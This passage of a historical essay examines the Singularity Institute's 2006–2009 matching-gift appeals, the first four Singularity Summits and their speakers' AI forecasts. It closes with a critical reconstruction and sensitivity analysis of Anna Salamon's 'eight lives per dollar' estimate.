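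The matching donor called "the ideas of a singularity scenario and Friendly AI" "relevant now". Ideas can be relevant in 2007 whether AI arrives in 2020 or 2100, so the phrase doesn't indicate when he expected it, although beside "urgent" it is easy to take as a hint that AI was close. He also credited the Institute with "unique contributions", a claim about how neglected its work was. That would be informative if he meant that nobody else was doing such work, but almost any research group's contributions are unique in some sense.

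By August, when Emerson advertised the second Summit in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, the subject was "an important 21st century issue", a description that allowed for any date up to 2100.

The Institute's most checkable promise was that the challenge would help pay for its own expansion "this year". It said it had built the infrastructure to expand its research, education and outreach in 2007. It did expand that year, starting a blog and an interview series, holding a larger Summit and making the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research. But Reinhart found that it took in more than it spent in 2007, and apparently used the surplus to cover a deficit in 2008. Saving some of the money was prudent, but it also means that the Institute did not need all the gifts as soon as the appeal implied.

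### What a matched dollar is worth

A charity with a matching offer tells donors that their money will go twice as far. The true multiplier is how much more the charity receives in total because of a donor's gift, divided by the size of that gift.

Suppose a donor gives $100 to the 2007 challenge, and other donors will not use up Thiel's $200,000 before the deadline. If Thiel keeps whatever goes unmatched, the gift brings the Institute $200, $100 from the donor and $100 from Thiel, so the multiplier is 2. If Thiel intends to give the full $200,000 regardless, the gift adds only the donor's $100 and the multiplier is 1, although the match makes the donor feel more effective.

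A donor can't tell whether Thiel would give the unmatched money anyway. If *p* is the probability that he would, the expected multiplier is 2 − *p*. A donor who puts *p* at 60 percent should count a matched $100 as $140.

The match was also capped, and in 2006 donors gave more than enough to reach the cap. If one of them had kept his $100, a later donor's unmatched $100 would have been matched instead, and Thiel would still have paid $100,000. The multiplier for the earlier gift was therefore 1, even if Thiel kept strictly to his terms. Matching adds the most to a single gift when the drive is going to fall short, as it did in 2007, so a donor who is confident that a drive will reach its goal has no reason to consider the match.

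Thiel's giving in 2007 is some evidence about *p*. He had pledged $200,000, but the filings show $125,000. If he had meant to give the full amount whether or not others matched it, the filings should show $200,000, so he probably held back the money that nobody had matched. The evidence isn't conclusive, because he may have paid the rest later or given more in a later year, in which case the match changed only when his money arrived.

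The calculation also depends on what Thiel does with matching money he doesn't give to the Institute. Fight Aging! called the Institute a "friendly competitor" of the Methuselah Foundation and noted that the two shared major donors and volunteers. The video that accompanied the 2007 challenge featured Aubrey de Grey, Methuselah's founder. If Thiel's $100 would otherwise have gone to research on aging, the donor's gift moved it from one cause to the other. The donor can then use the full multiplier of 2 only if they place no value on that research. A donor who values a dollar for Methuselah at half a dollar for the Institute should use 1.5, because the Institute gains $200 while aging research loses $100.

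### Whether a match draws in more gifts

Even if Thiel would have given his money anyway, his offer may have persuaded other people to give. The economists Dean Karlan and John List (2007) tested whether matching offers have this effect in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* In 2005 they sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to a liberal American political charity. A third of them, chosen at random, got an ordinary appeal. The rest got the same appeal with an offer to match each dollar they gave with one, two or three dollars.

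The match increased donations modestly. About 2.2 percent of those offered a match gave, compared with 1.8 percent of the others. The charity raised about 97 cents per letter instead of 81, an increase of 19 percent before counting the matching money. Larger matching ratios raised no more than one to one did. Nearly all of the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, so it may depend heavily on the audience.

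If the Institute's supporters responded as those donors did, they would have given about $84,000 in 2006 without the offer, instead of $100,000. The extra $16,000 is useful to a small charity, but the offer would have come nowhere near doubling what supporters gave. The result also casts doubt on whether the 2007 bonus raised donations, since it worked like a better matching ratio for early gifts. If the bonus did help, it was probably because of the 45-day deadline, which Karlan and List did not test.

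Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) got a less favorable result in *Matched Fundraising*. They wrote to 14,000 people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera, asking for money for a youth project. Some letters mentioned no large donor, others announced that a donor had already given €60,000, and others offered to use that money as a match. The average gift was about €74 with no large donor, about €92 with a one-to-one match, and about €132 when the letter simply announced the €60,000. The share of people who gave was similar in all three groups.

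This suggests that a large gift persuades people mainly by showing that somebody rich takes the project seriously, and that a match loses some of this effect because donors let the matching money replace some of their own. Opera lovers in Munich may have responded differently from people worried about AI in 2006. But the Institute was little known, and Thiel's reputation was a large part of what he brought to it, so announcing a plain gift of $100,000 from him might have raised more than the challenge did.

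### Small gifts and the public support test

The Institute also argued for small gifts on tax grounds, which did not depend on a match or on any date for AI. American tax law sets tighter limits on tax-deductible gifts to private foundations than to public charities, and it taxes the foundations' investment income. To stay a public charity, an organization like the Institute must show that its money comes from a reasonably broad public.

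The test adds up a charity's support over a set period, which was four years at the time of Thiel's challenges and which the tax authorities lengthened to five in 2008. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, and a married couple counts as one donor. A charity passes automatically if public support reaches one third of the total. If the share is between 10 percent and a third, the charity can still pass by showing that it actively seeks wider support and meets certain other conditions.

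Suppose a charity receives $1 million over four years, $800,000 of it from one donor and $200,000 in small gifts. Only $20,000 of the large donor's money counts as public support, which brings the total to $220,000, or 22 percent, so the charity has to argue that it still qualifies as publicly supported. To reach a third while keeping the full $800,000, it would need about $365,000 in small gifts, or $165,000 more.

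If a charity has one large donor and is exactly at the one-third line, every additional $100 in small gifts lets the large donor give about $219 more without putting the charity below the line. That is a better ratio than Thiel offered, but it applies only if the large donor wants to give more and is holding back because of the test. Small gifts don't have this extra value for a charity comfortably above the line.

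The Institute once told its supporters that it was running short of public support. That would have been unsurprising in its first years, when the Atkinses supplied so much of its money. The concern also gave Thiel a reason to insist on a match. If he gave one dollar for every dollar of small gifts, public support would be 52 percent of the total, with 50 percent coming from the small donors and 2 percent from the share of his gift that was allowed to count. An unconditional gift of the same size would have pushed the Institute toward the limit unless the small gifts came in anyway.

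By early 2011 the argument was probably much weaker. Staff told Karnofsky that Thiel gave $250,000 of the Institute's roughly $600,000 a year and that the rest came in small gifts. On those figures, public support would have been about 60 percent. If three other donors had each given a tenth of the income, it would have fallen to about 36 percent, just above the threshold. To tell whether a gift had this additional value, a small donor would have needed to know the Institute's current percentage.

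## The first three Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2008

The Institute had set aside part of the money from Thiel's first match for the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Until then it had argued its case mostly on mailing lists, on its website and in bulletins to a few supporters. The summit gave it a full auditorium and press coverage, but most of the speakers had their own views on when AI would arrive.

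### Stanford, May 2006

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about language, minds and computers, hosted the event, and admission was free. The university's name gave valuable credibility to the Institute, a charity whose best-known researcher had no degree. The Institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a student transhumanist club and United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company Kurzweil was involved in. When Fight Aging! called the Institute the main force behind the Summit, Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate and that the Summit was "a Stanford event".

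The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the SL4 mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, placed the creation of superintelligence in "the coming decades". Only Kurzweil gave specific years. He expected computers to converse well enough by 2029 to pass for human in the Turing test, and civilization to be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Todd Davies of the host program said that some people wanted to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous. The release did not call for action soon.

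More than 1,800 people attended the Stanford summit and another 1,000 were on the waiting list, according to a publicist's account in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Two years earlier, the Institute's bulletin had listed fewer than a dozen donors. CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* focused on Kurzweil, invited readers to send in business plans for the Singularity and did not mention the Institute. A San Francisco Chronicle preview, reprinted in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, did however quote Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence could be "very, very good if we get it right", and just as bad if we don't.

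The second speaker, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, had already published his doubts about Kurzweil's ideas. He used his own cartoons to rebut Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds into computers, as steve.blog's *Short attention span theater* (2006) recounts. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account, says Hofstadter's best point was that the whole subject needed much more rigorous discussion. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the Singularity. He talked about his self-driving car and predicted that robots would drive reliably in cities by 2010.

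Dick Lepre wrote on Daily Kos that even among the speakers who accepted Kurzweil's general thesis, most were "less aggressive about the timeline". He was also stunned by how many of them feared a disaster. Another attendee, quoted in the Fight Aging! roundup, noticed that the speakers most hostile to technological change got the loudest applause. Future Memes' *Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006) complained that the speakers had no common vocabulary, which left listeners to work out what each one meant by the Singularity.

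A reader commenting on the April notice on Fight Aging! quoted pages of the Institute's website that still spoke of its mission "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked why people who feared a catastrophe would want to hurry the Singularity. Someone replying for the Institute admitted that parts of the site were four or five years out of date and hoped to update them after the Summit.

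### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on one forecast about hardware and another about software. In the questions and answers on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the computing power needed to match a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and $1,000 of hardware to reach it by 2020.

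An error in the brain estimate would not move these dates much. He acknowledged that some estimates were lower by a factor of 100, but he also said that computing power per dollar roughly doubled every year. At that rate, a factor of 100 takes fewer than seven doublings, so the dates would shift by less than seven years.

The software was a harder problem, and Kurzweil planned to get it by studying the brain. He said that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling each year and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected good models of all of them by the mid-2020s, and human-level AI a few years later.

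He defended this to AI researchers in July 2006, two months after the Stanford Summit. Notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, record his argument that the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain. The genome's size limits how long the instructions can be, but it is much weaker evidence of how long researchers will need to understand them, since even short instructions can be very hard to work out from what they produce.

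Critics replied that brain science was nowhere near finished. As Lepre remembered it, Kurzweil answered at Stanford that the Human Genome Project had completed about 1 percent of its work halfway through its planned fifteen years, and did the rest in the next five. Going from 1 percent to 100 takes fewer than seven doublings, so a project can look hopeless shortly before it succeeds. But the geneticists knew the genome's length and could count the letters they had read. Nobody could say in 2006 whether science understood 1 percent of intelligence or a millionth of it, and starting from a millionth would take about thirteen more doublings than starting from 1 percent.

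The 2045 date came from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then provide (10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the same as all living human brains combined. Kurzweil placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

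He did not explain why he set the threshold at a billion. AI Impacts points out that machines matching the whole human race, which he expected in the early 2030s, would seem disruptive enough. It also notes that he never measured software progress in years, so readers could not tell whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

His forecast also required the growth rate to increase. Going from 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. At one doubling a year, it would take until 2053.

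### Yudkowsky on popular futurism

Ten days before the Stanford Summit, SL4 member Bob Seidensticker asked whether people who knew better should warn about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky replied that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it", unless he spent his life on the job, and that he had "larger fish to fry". He wrote that it would be easier to build an AI than to get people "to stop trying ...".

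He was kinder about Kurzweil, whom he considered a serious and honest futurist. His largest criticism was that *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true". He based this on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it includes. In one experiment, psychologists described a politically active woman named Linda to 142 students, and 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They were wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

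"Someone will create AI" must be at least as probable as "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain", because the second claim adds a detail that could be wrong. A forecast with ten independent details, each 90 percent likely, has only about a 35 percent chance of being right in full.

Yudkowsky admitted that his argument was not enough to refute Kurzweil's book. To do that, he would have to show that a particular detail was wrong, because the same complaint would apply to a physics textbook. He considered some of Kurzweil's broad predictions probable, though not the reasons Kurzweil gave for them. His argument does count against naming a single year, because "AI by 2029" is less probable than "AI at some time".

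A researcher could reasonably decide that correcting futurists was a poor use of his time, but the Institute was helping to publicize forecasts. Emerson was a media contact for the press release with Kurzweil's dates, and Yudkowsky himself had forwarded it to SL4 in April.

### San Francisco, September 2007

The Institute organized the second Summit itself, at the Palace of Fine Arts, with financial support from Thiel. Tickets for the two days cost $50, including lunches and a reception. Emerson said such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he had kept the price low to raise awareness.

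Emerson's press release, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, was much more urgent than the one from Stanford. He wrote that people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over how advanced AI would turn out, and that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues. The fundraising made the same claims of urgency and neglect, and the release again gave no date.

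Thiel was more cautious in the same release, saying that people had long predicted AI was "right around the corner" and that there had been many disappointments. Mediamatic's event notice, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), noted that similar claims were fifty years old and asked, "What is different now?" Thiel's answer, reported by Abate (2007) in the Chronicle article *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, was that the pendulum had swung too far and people now underestimated AI. He pointed to recent progress in hardware, software, cognitive science and networks. Admitting the old failures made him more believable, but it didn't show how much more progress AI needed.

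The release also quoted Hofstadter's remarks from the year before, although he did not speak at the 2007 summit. He had said that the Singularity idea, "even if it seems wild", raised a cloud of questions about humanity and its technologies. Because this cloud was "mysterious and rapidly approaching", he thought it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to look into what was coming.

A quotation from a doubter was more useful here than one from a believer. Readers would expect Kurzweil to recommend a conference on the Singularity, but Hofstadter had won a Pulitzer Prize and had argued against Kurzweil on the Institute's own stage. Hofstadter also asked only that somebody study superintelligence, which a reader could support while thinking it unlikely, so the quotation appealed to people who would have rejected a predicted date for its arrival.

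It also added urgency, since "rapidly approaching" suggests that little time is left. The phrase describes a cloud of questions rather than a machine, but a hurried reader could easily miss this. The release left out his objections to Kurzweil, so people who had not been at Stanford may not have realized he was a skeptic.

Several speakers gave widely differing dates. Kurzweil, who appeared by video link, expected AI before 2030, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for Reason magazine. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss thought it would "almost certainly" take less than ten years and "quite likely" less than five, which meant by about 2012. James Hughes, who ran an institute on the ethics of new technology, considered machine minds beyond the human level very likely within fifty years, or by 2057, according to his *Waiting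 for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007).

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He said that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much products improve. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, and thirty years later a far more capable iMac cost $1,149. This is a fair point about the statistics, but Norvig's figures still suggest that computing can improve exponentially for decades without speeding up everything else.

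The keynote speaker was Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot. He was confident that machines with general intelligence would come. "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'," he told the audience, according to goatchurch's 2007 transcript in *The Panasonic Professor*. But he gave no year, and quoted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

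Brooks called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". He argued that people wrongly imagine today's world with a superintelligence added to it. He said Parisians watching the first balloons in 1783 could not have foreseen aircraft noise, and that by the time general AI arrives, people may have brain implants and live among robots. If he was right, there may be no single moment to forecast. Anne Corwin (2007) reports in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that he also raised the possibility that humans are not smart enough to build such an AI. He thought one was about as likely to emerge by accident as a Boeing 747 was to come together in someone's backyard.

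### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky spoke after Brooks and tried to clear up the confusion over vocabulary by dividing talk of the Singularity into three schools, each with a mild claim and a strong one. He published the argument on the Institute's blog later that month.

Accelerating Change was Kurzweil's school. Its mild claim is that people expect change to continue at its recent pace, but technology builds on itself, so change speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so one can predict "with fair precision" when AI will arrive. This is the only one of the three strong claims that produces dates.

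Event Horizon was Vinge's school, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. Its mild form holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction, and its strong form that nobody can predict anything about that future. The argument is that only a superhuman mind could predict what another would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

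This school concerns what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, so Vinge could forecast the arrival date without contradicting himself. But its strong claim, that nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence will do, would have defeated the Institute's appeals for money. If the claim were true, nobody could design a superintelligence to be friendly, and donors would have no reason to fund the attempt. The chess example doesn't really support the claim, because a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win.

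The third school, the Intelligence Explosion, was the view of Good and Yudkowsky. In its mild version, smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. The strong version is the runaway case of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, with *k* above 1. Yudkowsky told the audience that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. This school predicts that intelligence will increase quickly once the process begins, though "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway", and gives no starting date.

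Corwin thought that the first school regarded progress as "linear", which is nearly the opposite of its claim, and found that school mostly absurd. Bailey described all three schools fairly, but ended his article with the predictions of Kurzweil and Voss and told readers to get ready for "a really fast ride".

### San Jose, October 2008

The third Summit took place on 25 October 2008 in a smaller theater in San Jose. The press release, which Joshua Fox (2008) forwarded to SL4 in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, named the Institute as host and Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the Summit's founders. The Summit's partners included Thiel's hedge fund, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and Cartmell Holdings, presumably connected with Brian Cartmell, a large donor to the Institute in 2007.

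The release included two very different timelines. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, thought the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050. Vinge called the creation of superhuman intelligence "imminent", but the release made clear that the quotation came from his 1993 essay, and no such intelligence had appeared in the fifteen years since.

*The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008) reports that Vinge told an interviewer on stage that he still expected the Singularity by 2030, barring a major disaster. He did not defend this forecast with trend curves. "Classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed," he said, and he advised people to plan for several possible futures instead.

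Dharmendra Modha of IBM said his laboratory had simulated a rat brain at a tenth of real speed, and expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018. The simulation would be only a step toward AI, and he also reminded the audience that no existing computer could "even remotely mimic" the abilities of the human mind, as TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* reports. Pete Estep, whose foundation wanted to connect brains to computers, declined to judge whether a Singularity within twenty years was feasible. He thought it might be near, and that this possibility should change how people plan.

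| Summit | Speaker | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Sebastian Thrun | Most miles driven by robot cars | 2030 |
| 2006 | Ray Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| 2007 | Peter Voss | AI | Quite likely by 2012, almost certainly by 2017 |
| 2007 | James Hughes | Machine minds beyond the human level | Very likely by 2057 |
| 2008 | Dharmendra Modha | Full-speed simulation of a human brain | 2018 |
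| 2008 | Vernor Vinge | The Singularity | 2030 |
| 2008 | Justin Rattner (in the press release) | Machines catch up with humans | 2050 |

The science journalist John Horgan took up Norvig's objection from the year before. He listed fields where progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the war on cancer, and accused believers in the Singularity of rhetoric better suited to religion than to science. Kurzweil agreed that many technologies do not improve exponentially, but said that medicine would once it became an information science. He showed graphs from his book with data added for about 2002 to 2007. The new data supported his claim about computing but did not show whether better computing would cure cancer, which was Horgan's question.

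The economist James Miller was then asked how believing in the Singularity differed from a Christian's belief in the end of time, and he said that the two were essentially the same. He argued that people who expected a technological paradise in twenty or thirty years would save less, and would avoid danger in order to live to see it. By his reasoning, expecting the Singularity soon could also make people more willing to donate, since they would have less use for savings, but he does not seem to have made that point.

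### What the famous forecasters brought the Institute

Kurzweil clearly brought the Summits an audience. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who spoke at Stanford, referred to the event on Boing Boing a year later as "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit". In San Jose, Wood found Kurzweil clear and restrained, admired his updated graphs and left convinced that the Singularity would soon enter every serious discussion of the future. The Singularity Institute was a little-known charity in 2008 and could hardly have had that effect by itself.

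The predicted dates may have mattered less than the speakers' names. Between 600 and 700 people paid to attend in 2007, when Kurzweil appeared only on video and the keynote speaker gave no date. That Summit also did more for the Institute's cause than the first one had. Bailey told his readers that they should "hope for and support" the Institute's effort to build a friendly AI first if nobody could stop others from secretly building AI. Wood named Estep's talk, which gave no date, as one of the most thought-provoking of the day.

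Reporters confused the Institute with Kurzweil, its most famous guest. Fox News' *Scientists fear day computers become smarter than humans*, a report on the 2007 Summit, called him "director of the Singularity Institute" and said that he had set the date of the singularity at 2029. That was his date for human-level AI; his date for the Singularity was 2045. Scientific American later gave him the same title. He did sit on the Institute's board of directors, but most readers would have assumed that he ran the Institute. Some academics later confused the two as well.

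The same Fox News report quoted Yudkowsky as saying that being unable to predict the exact day was "no excuse for closing your eyes and refusing to think about it". This was a good answer to people who dismissed AI because nobody could say when it would arrive. But the quote appeared after Kurzweil's date of 2029, and readers could easily take it as a small reservation about that date rather than a different way of thinking.

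The association was probably worth it in these years, because the Institute needed people to listen more than it needed a precise reputation. But one sentence saying that the speakers' forecasts were their own would have prevented much of the confusion, and none of the three press releases included one.

### Appeals for money around the Summits

None of the three press releases asked for donations. The Summits don't look like fundraisers either. The first was free. In 2007, 700 tickets at $50 each would have brought in at most $35,000, and the Institute had to provide lunches and a reception out of that. Staff could have approached donors at a private reception for speakers, reporters and "friends of the Institute" after the Stanford Summit, but the published accounts don't mention an appeal.

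The Institute used the Summit to publicize an appeal in May 2007. On May 10, the day the $400,000 matching challenge began, Boing Boing ran a notice about the challenge and another by Doctorow saying that recordings of the Stanford talks were online, with thanks to "Tyler", evidently Emerson. Readers could watch famous people discuss the Singularity and then find out where to donate. Some would have heard Kurzweil's dates just before reading an appeal whose only timeframe was "the coming decades".

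The closest thing to a spoken appeal from these years is a five-minute talk that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 for what he called a small conference. He said that technologies to improve on human intelligence would begin to appear "sometime in the next few decades", that almost nobody was paying serious attention, and that "the marginal impact of additional efforts could be huge". These were the three usual fundraising claims. He then named his nonprofit and asked interested listeners to come and talk to him. The talk did not estimate what a dollar might do, and the Institute first gave a Summit audience a figure in 2009.

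## The 2009 Summit and the figure of eight lives per dollar

The Summit moved to New York in 2009, and Anna Salamon, one of the Institute's newest researchers, gave the first and last talks. In the last, she estimated that work on AI risk would save about eight lives per dollar. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. Supporters and critics were still repeating the number four years later, often without the warning.

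### The New York Summit

The Singularity Institute (2009) announced the event in a July press release that promised discussion of "complex, long-term issues". The release gave no date for AI and described the Institute as a nonprofit that studied "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies". The only hint of urgency came from Kurzweil, who said the conference improved every year "as we get closer to the Singularity".

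More than 800 people came to the 92nd Street Y, a cultural center in Manhattan, on 3 and 4 October. The theme was "Thinking About Thinking". Myers (2009), in the Forbes report *Machine Intelligence*, gives the price of a weekend ticket as $498, about ten times the 2007 price. At full price, 800 tickets would have brought in almost $400,000, not far below the Institute's annual running costs. Some people surely paid less, and the Institute had to stage more than 30 talks and panels, so the profit may have been small.

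Guest speakers again gave the dates. Kurzweil kept to 2029, according to the press reports collected in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute thought that emulating a human brain, or running a working copy of it on a computer, was only 20 years away. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee said that general AI was "possible within 10 years". An attendee recorded this remark in *Singularity Summit: Exchange Notes?* (2009) and found Arel "awfully vague" about his results.

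Salamon, the Institute's own speaker, gave no date in her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She said "we don't know the year" and set aside Moore's law and similar trends. She argued that an intelligence explosion would change the world faster than people could think, and concluded that the time to think about shaping it was now. An early start is a sensible precaution when nobody knows the date, but it does not follow from her argument that people had to begin in 2009.

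Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that no one at the opening sessions disputed that machines would become more intelligent than people. Thiel listed seven scenarios and asked the audience to raise their hands for the one that worried them most. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society that live-blogged the Summit, estimated that 10 percent chose robots killing everyone. About 30 percent chose the Singularity taking too long, to laughter and applause. Thiel said a delay might be the most dangerous scenario, and recalled that Americans had once expected soaring wages and short working hours.

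The audience was laughing, so the show of hands is weak evidence of what people believed. But the Institute was by now asking for money to make AI safe, while its most important donor was telling its audience that slow progress might be a greater danger than hostile AI. Anyone who really feared delay more would want to pay for faster AI research.

Near the end of the second day, Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey sat on a panel that MIRI lists as "Changing the world". Vassar asked when each of them had realized he wanted to change the world. Thiel said that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that after he realized there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". The New Atlantis reported scattered laughter and applause, and said that he seemed to make the audience uncomfortable.

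De Grey gave the most practical answer. He had wanted to be a great pianist until he noticed that there were already plenty of them, and he later began working on aging because he was horrified that nobody was trying to stop it. This is the basic argument for working on neglected causes. He also recommended embarrassing people who defend aging, while Thiel preferred to explain his views patiently, since people may have deep reasons for what they believe. The published account of the panel doesn't mention any panelist estimating his chance of success, which Salamon tried to do when she spoke next.

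### Salamon's closing talk

The talk was called "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". Salamon began by saying that people tend to act out roles instead of pursuing goals. For example, someone might spend four years in medical school because being a doctor seems important, without first looking up what different jobs pay. She advised people to write down rough estimates, even bad ones, and to think harder wherever the stakes looked high. According to The New Atlantis, she "breezes through" the numbers after this strangely long introduction.

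Her example was the risk from AI. A viewer who borrowed her figures for a LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists four probabilities:

- *a*, the chance that people eventually build AI, if nothing else wipes them out first: 80 percent
- *d*, the chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone: 80 percent
- *s*, the chance that people manage to build safeguards: 40 percent
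- *w*, the chance that current work is what saves them: 30 percent

Multiplied together, these come to 7.7 percent, which Salamon gave as 7 percent. The world had about 7 billion people, so a 7 percent chance of saving all of them equals 490 million lives saved on average.

Her 7 percent figure was the chance that current work would prevent the end of the world. The New Atlantis guessed that it was the chance of the world ending, but her inputs imply a much higher risk. They give a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that AI arrives and would be deadly without safeguards, and a 60 percent chance that people then fail to build the safeguards. The chance that AI kills everyone is therefore about 38 percent.

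About twelve and a half minutes into the recording, she divided the benefit into small pieces. Half a day of a person's time came to "something like 800 lives", and so did $100 of funding. A slide behind her gave the same figures. If *N* is the number of lives at stake and *C* is the cost of the work, her calculation was:

lives per dollar = (*N* × *a* × *d* × *s* × *w*) ÷ *C*

The value of *C* is missing because the viewer did not copy it and The New Atlantis mentions only "some dollar amount". Since the answer was eight lives per dollar, *C* must have been about $61 million (490 million ÷ 8), or $67 million if she used the unrounded 7.7 percent. These figures are derived from her answer, so they can't show whether the cost was realistic.

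At 800 lives per half-day, 490 million lives correspond to about 610,000 half-days, or roughly 1,200 years of full-time work. $61 million would pay for that work at about $50,000 per researcher per year, a plausible salary for 2009. Salamon therefore seems to have been thinking of a large research effort, such as a hundred people working for twelve years.

The 7 percent makes more sense as an estimate for the whole field than as the chance that the Institute's own work would save the world, which is how the viewer took it. The Institute was spending about half a million dollars a year, so $61 million would have run it for about 120 years. If the estimate was for the whole field, a donor would still have needed some reason to think that a gift to the Institute would do as much good as the field's average dollar.

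### How far the result depends on each guess

The formula only multiplies and divides, so halving any of the probabilities halves the answer. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at Salamon's values, with *C* at the reconstructed $61 million.

| Input changed | From | To | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8 | $0.13 |
| AI is eventually built | 80% | 10% | 1 | $1 |
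| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | 10% | 1 | $1 |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | 10% | 2 | $0.50 |
| Current work is what saves them | 30% | 10% | 2.7 | $0.38 |
| Current work is what saves them | 30% | 0.01% | 0.0027 | $375 |
| Cost of the work | $61 million | $610 million | 0.8 | $1.25 |

Errors in the four probabilities could make the estimate at most about 13 times too low, since raising them all to 100 percent would give roughly 100 lives per dollar. There is no limit on how much too high the estimate could be, because a probability can be a thousand or a million times too high.

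The calculation hardly depends on when AI arrives. Salamon's 80 percent was the probability that AI would be built at any time before some other disaster, so AI in 2020 and AI in 2120 count equally. A skeptic who counted only AI built within 20 years, and gave that a 10 percent chance, would still get one life per dollar. The Institute had a separate forecasting website that autumn for putting probabilities on dates.

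Timing could also affect the last probability, since research from 2009 is less likely to be decisive if later generations have a century to redo it. Suppose that research has a 30 percent chance of being decisive if AI arrives before 2060 and a 3 percent chance if it arrives later, and that the two periods are equally likely. The average is then 16.5 percent, and a dollar saves 4.4 lives instead of eight.

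The effect of the research is far more uncertain than that. Nobody had ever made a superhuman AI safe, so Salamon had no track record to show that the right figure was 30 percent rather than 0.01 percent, a difference that changes the answer by a factor of 3,000. A donor checking her estimate would have learned much more by asking what the researchers could achieve than when AI was due.

Her claim that the bargain was robust has some basis. In 2009 GiveWell estimated that the health charity VillageReach could save lives for under $1,000 each. Eight lives per dollar is 8,000 times better than one life per $1,000, so a single tenfold error would not change which charity looked best. But if all four of her probabilities were ten times too high, her estimate would be 10,000 times too high, and a life would cost $1,250.

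A cost of a few cents per life isn't absurd in itself when everyone on Earth is at stake. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill later estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents per expected life saved. But astronomers can count asteroids and date craters, while Salamon's inputs were all matters of judgment.

The calculation also counted only about as many people as were then alive. This made Salamon's figure cautious in one respect, since including humanity's potential descendants, whom she had mentioned in her opening talk, would have made it enormously larger.

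### What the formula leaves out

The inputs depend on one another, so changing only one can give a misleading result. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to make safe might raise the chance of safeguards from 40 percent to 100 percent. The formula then gives 20 lives per dollar, even though the donation would hardly be needed. This person would also need to lower the chance that current work makes the difference, since others would succeed without it.

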